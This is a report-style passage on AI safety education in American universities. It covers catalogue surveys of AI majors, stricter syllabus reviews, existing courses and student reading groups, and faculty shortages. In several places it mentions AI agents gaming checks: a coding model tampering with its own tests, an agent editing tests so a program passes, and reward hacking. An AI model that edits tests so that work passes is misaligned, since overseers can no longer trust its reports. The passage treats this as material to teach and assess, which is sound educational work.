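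The third entry shows how an ethics lecture could pass for AI safety. Suppose a teacher spends one class on "safe and responsible AI", discussing a lending model that discriminates and a chatbot that should refuse to give dangerous advice. The department describes the class accurately, and an ABET evaluator could accept it as "responsible AI". A researcher then counts the degree, in good faith, among those that teach AI safety, even though the students never heard that a coding model might tamper with its own tests.

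In the spring of 2026, Muzny and colleagues sorted the required courses of 66 American AI majors and 87 AI minors into types. They found that 25 majors (37.9 percent) and 21 minors (24.1 percent) required a course in the ethics of AI. Their list includes "Responsible/Ethical AI" but no type for AI safety, so a required course on alignment would have to go under that heading or under "Miscellaneous AI". Someone could therefore wrongly cite the 37.9 percent as the share of AI majors that require AI safety, or as proof that no new requirement is needed.

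Other researchers have used stricter rules. *Teaching Machine Learning to Software Engineers* (2026) compared a list of topics with the required courses at five universities and counted a topic only if the course materials named it. A broad course title was not enough, so the course on safety-critical software would not count. *Bridging Technical AI, Societal Impacts, and Workforce Competencies in AI Education* (2026) describes a more detailed review of 16 AI courses. The researchers read the syllabi, weekly topics, objectives and assignments, and ask whether a course connects each harm to the technical mechanism behind it and whether the teacher assesses the skills listed in the syllabus. The project is unfinished and its sample is small, but those two questions would distinguish a lesson on reward hacking from a general discussion of responsibility.

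### What a better check would collect

A better check of AI safety teaching would need evidence from inside courses. For each department in a sample, researchers could ask for:

- the weekly schedule of every required course that claims to cover the subject, and the share of majors who took it;
- assignments and exam questions on the subject, with some marked student work;
- the training of the people who taught it;
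- the same material for an established topic, such as testing ordinary software, so that a gap in AI safety can be told apart from poor record-keeping;
- the results of a short practical test, given before the course and again a year after it.

For the practical test, students might read the record of an AI agent's work on a program and explain why the program passed all its tests. Whatever the course was called, a student who notices that the agent edited the tests has learned something useful.

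Departments already assemble much of this for the NSA or ABET, so the request would be familiar. But the NSA gives departments a title in return, and researchers would have nothing to offer. They would probably hear mainly from departments that are proud of their teaching, and would have to report how many refused.

Counting courses in catalogues would still be a sensible start, because it takes little effort and most of the tools already exist. Muzny and colleagues collect degree requirements with software and a language model, then check the results by hand, which matters because about a third of the web links the software first found were wrong. They repeat the collection roughly once a semester. If they added a strictly defined course type for AI safety, they would produce the first national count of such courses in AI degree requirements. The count would need to be repeated regularly,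 since the number of AI majors they found rose from 62 to 73 between January and April 2026.

### The courses that exist now

No complete survey of AI safety teaching in universities seems to exist. The closest is a scan in *Beyond Prompting* by the Tokyo researchers Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen (2026), who call it illustrative. They reviewed the public pages of courses at Stanford, Princeton, Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon and MIT, as well as BlueDot Impact's programs and several offerings in Japan. They graded how much structured technical practice each included, such as attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon got a "Yes". The Japanese courses mostly taught ethics and general knowledge of AI, and got "Limited" or "Varies".

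Such grading is hard even in this small scan. Tan and colleagues describe coding projects at Princeton that repeat or extend published safety research, but their table rates the course's technical practice as "Limited". They also did not record whether any degree requires these courses, which is what an advocate of a requirement would most want to know.

Tan and colleagues taught their own seven-week elective, with no programming, to 35 students, mostly at graduate level. Only 19 answered the final survey, in which they rated themselves. About four-fifths of them said they had at least somewhat achieved the course's aims, including the one on ethics and safety, and two said they had not achieved the aims at all. The survey shows that students liked the course, but measuring what they learned would have required a test before and after it.

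Other courses are known mainly because their teachers write about them. In *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, the head teaching assistant for Boaz Barak's course shares its materials so that other universities can run something similar. In the discussion under *Call for suggestions*, a post about planning an AI safety course, teachers mentioned others at Toronto, Stanford and Princeton. *AI Safety and Alignment* (Barez, 2025) advertised a five-day course at Oxford with guest lecturers from Google DeepMind.

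Students run some of the teaching. Berkeley's course is student-led, and MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), a reading group at MIT, met weekly for eight weeks with teaching assistants and assigned no work between meetings. Groups like these can start quickly because they don't need a faculty vote, but they reach people who are already interested and may disappear when the organisers graduate. On this evidence, AI safety teaching is about where security teaching was in the 1990s, with a few courses at well-known universities and no sign that computing majors in general have to take one.

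### Who could teach it

The shortage of teachers is already severe for AI in general. *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (Cowit, Tadimalla and colleagues, 2025) reports a Computing Research Association survey of 149 academic units that typically award more than 200 computing degrees a year. Of the 56 that replied, 95 percent named a lack of faculty as the main obstacle to offering more AI courses. Only 34 percent had offered more than two different undergraduate AI courses that year, and 60 percent did not require any AI course for their general computing degree. Departments with a shortage may have been more likely to reply, but small colleges probably find hiring harder than these large departments do.

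The association also held 32 online discussions with 202 people from 41 states who were involved in AI education. Participants said professors had little time to retrain and that updating courses or creating new ones was a heavy burden. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, had already warned in *AI Faculty Shortages* that computer science departments across the country did not have enough faculty to meet the demand for AI teaching.

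Nobody seems to have counted the professors who could teach AI safety, but the field has an estimated total of about 600 technical researchers worldwide. If all of them left research and moved to the United States to teach, there would be roughly one for each of the 569 institutions in Muzny and colleagues' survey. Most departments therefore will not be able to offer a full required course taught by specialists for many years.

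A two-hour lesson is much more feasible because it doesn't need a specialist. Someone who already teaches machine learning could probably prepare a class on reward hacking in a few days with borrowed materials. Thousands of people have received training in teaching security through a single national center, which shows that such preparation can be organised on a large scale. Participants in the association's discussions asked for this kind of help, including training in AI ethics and a central collection of free teaching materials.

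A professor with no background in AI safety may well fill a short lesson on it with the fairness and privacy cases she already knows, and the catalogue entry would look the same. Including a marked exercise in the borrowed materials would make this easier to prevent, because the department could then show an evaluator what its students had done.
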